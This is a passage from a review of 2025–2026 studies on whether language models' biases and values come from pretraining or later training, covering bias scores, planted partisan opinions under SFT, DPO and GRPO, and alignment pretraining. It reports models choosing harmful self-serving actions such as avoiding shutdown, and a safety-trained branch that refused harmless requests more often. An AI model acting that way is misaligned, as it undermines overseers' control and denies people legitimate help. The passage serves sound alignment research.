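Instruction tuning could also be the source of a model's biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this for 32 cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a bias score.

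Researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. If the models' biases came from the instruction data, they should be similar among models trained on the same dataset, whereas if they came from pretraining, they should be similar among models that started from the same pretrained model.

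The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. The team used the silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fitted. The score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for grouping by instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared datasets showed the same pattern.

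Even 0.10 is low, so pretraining was only the better of two weak predictors. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and both were trained with LoRA, which biases the results towards the starting model. Supervised training involves no reward model or KL penalty, so the study doesn't isolate either route. It does show that a pretrained model's tendencies can survive a stage of training to which the formula doesn't apply.

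### Planting an opinion and trying to remove it

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained the values into the base model themselves, so they knew exactly what it preferred. They collected 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the US answer differently. With supervised training on different mixtures of these answers, they produced eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then used various methods to train each version further on new mixtures.

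A second round of supervised training on nearly balanced data made the model neutral, whatever opinion had been planted in it. DPO on balanced data, however, left models close to where they had started, and making a strongly partisan model neutral took a clear majority of opposing answers.

The formula predicts this difference. Supervised training fits the new data without reference to the old model. In DPO, evenly split comparisons mean equal rewards, which preserve the base odds. To cancel base odds of k to 1, the share of comparisons favouring the other side has to be

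k^β / (1 + k^β).

Suppose the base model prefers one of two answers, and a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on comparisons between them. At β = 0.1, the tuned policy gives the two answers equal probability when 61% of comparisons favour the less likely answer if the base odds are 99 to 1, and 67% if they are 999 to 1. This matches the finding that stronger initial opinions required more opposing data.

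For some starting models, no mixture restored neutrality when training included GRPO. The exact optimum has no such limit, but GRPO gets no learning signal if a model gives the same partisan answer in every sample.

This experiment comes closest of those here to isolating the KL route. The training signal came from the survey answers, so there was no inherited reward bias, and the team controlled the starting opinions directly. But because they used supervised training to do this, the study shows how later training affects an existing opinion, not how deeply pretraining embeds one.

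Models that ended up with the same political leaning could still differ in how easily further training changed their answers. The team took models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training and trained them on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage switched on 28% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, while those that had started out Republican switched on 83%. After only two stages, the rates were much closer, at 26% and 37%.

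The team also had partisan models answer ordinary problems, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions shifted towards their teacher's, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Values can therefore also pass from one model to another without a KL penalty or a reward model.

### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

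The most direct test is to change the pretraining data, keep all later training the same and see what survives. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using 6.9-billion-parameter models and 500 billion tokens of web text. In one version, about 1% of the data was synthetic text about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, while in another the AI systems behaved badly. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown.

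Before any further training, the model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time, and the one trained on text about badly behaved AI chose it 51% of the time. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless after this training, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time.

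If the later training had only added the same reward term to both models, the difference between their log odds would not have changed. It fell from 2.1 to about 1.7, so most of it survived. This is only a rough check, because the rates are averages over thousands of questions and the prompts were not identical.

The model trained on the negative stories, however, chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model after both went through the same later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a tendency may be easier to train away if the model has learned to represent it clearly. The formula has no such mechanism, since under the same reward a higher base probability leads to a higher final probability.

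These runs used no separate reward model, so inheritance from a reward model can't explain what survived of the base model's values. DPO's KL penalty may have contributed, but the instruction tuning before it has no such penalty, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found an effect of pretraining data that neither route explains. Starting from a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model, they varied only the last 500 million tokens before instruction tuning. They trained one branch on ordinary web text and the other on harmful scenarios with critiques and safer revisions. After the same instruction tuning, the two branches refused harmful requests about equally often and performed about equally well on other tests.

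The same DPO training on general helpfulness then cut refusals by 32 percentage points in the web branch and 24 in the safety branch. GRPO on an arithmetic task, with an automatic reward and a KL penalty, cut refusals by 17 and 6 points respectively, though both branches learned the arithmetic equally well. The branches had the same rewards and penalties and seemingly similar base models, so the formula would suggest similar results. The arithmetic reward does not cover harmful requests, so the loss of refusals must have come through shared parameters.

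Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal distributions over responses, so the base models may have differed in ways the tests missed. The effect also shrank with a smaller window, from 9 points when the window was 1% of earlier pretraining to about half a point when it was 0.01%. The safety branch also refused harmless requests more often, so the trait that survived was a general habit of refusing.

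In the newest of these experiments, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each reflection comments on the document from the point of view of an assistant with a fixed set of written principles. They trained some models on the reflections throughout pretraining and others only in its final phase, then gave all of them the same supervised training on conversations that expressed the same principles.

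Models with 3 billion parameters that had seen the reflections from the start followed the principles more closely and chose harmful actions less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Adding the reflections only at the end gave no improvement on the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

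Tice and colleagues had found late exposure nearly as effective as exposure throughout: after all training, the rate of harmful choices was 15% with late exposure and 13% with exposure throughout. The two studies used different texts and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. The result on resisting attacks also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected refusals only when it came last. Early exposure may matter more for how a model weighs one value against another, and late exposure for whether it refuses.

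The experiment by Minder and colleagues isolates neither route, because the later training was purely supervised. It was also an easy test of whether the planted values would survive, because the later training reinforced them. The benefits shrank when the later conversations did not match the planted values.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model acquired compassion towards animals from texts added late in pretraining. This value survived further training on coding but weakened considerably after training on general helpfulness. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one set of texts, but it suggests that a value's survival depends on whether later training covers the same kinds of situation.
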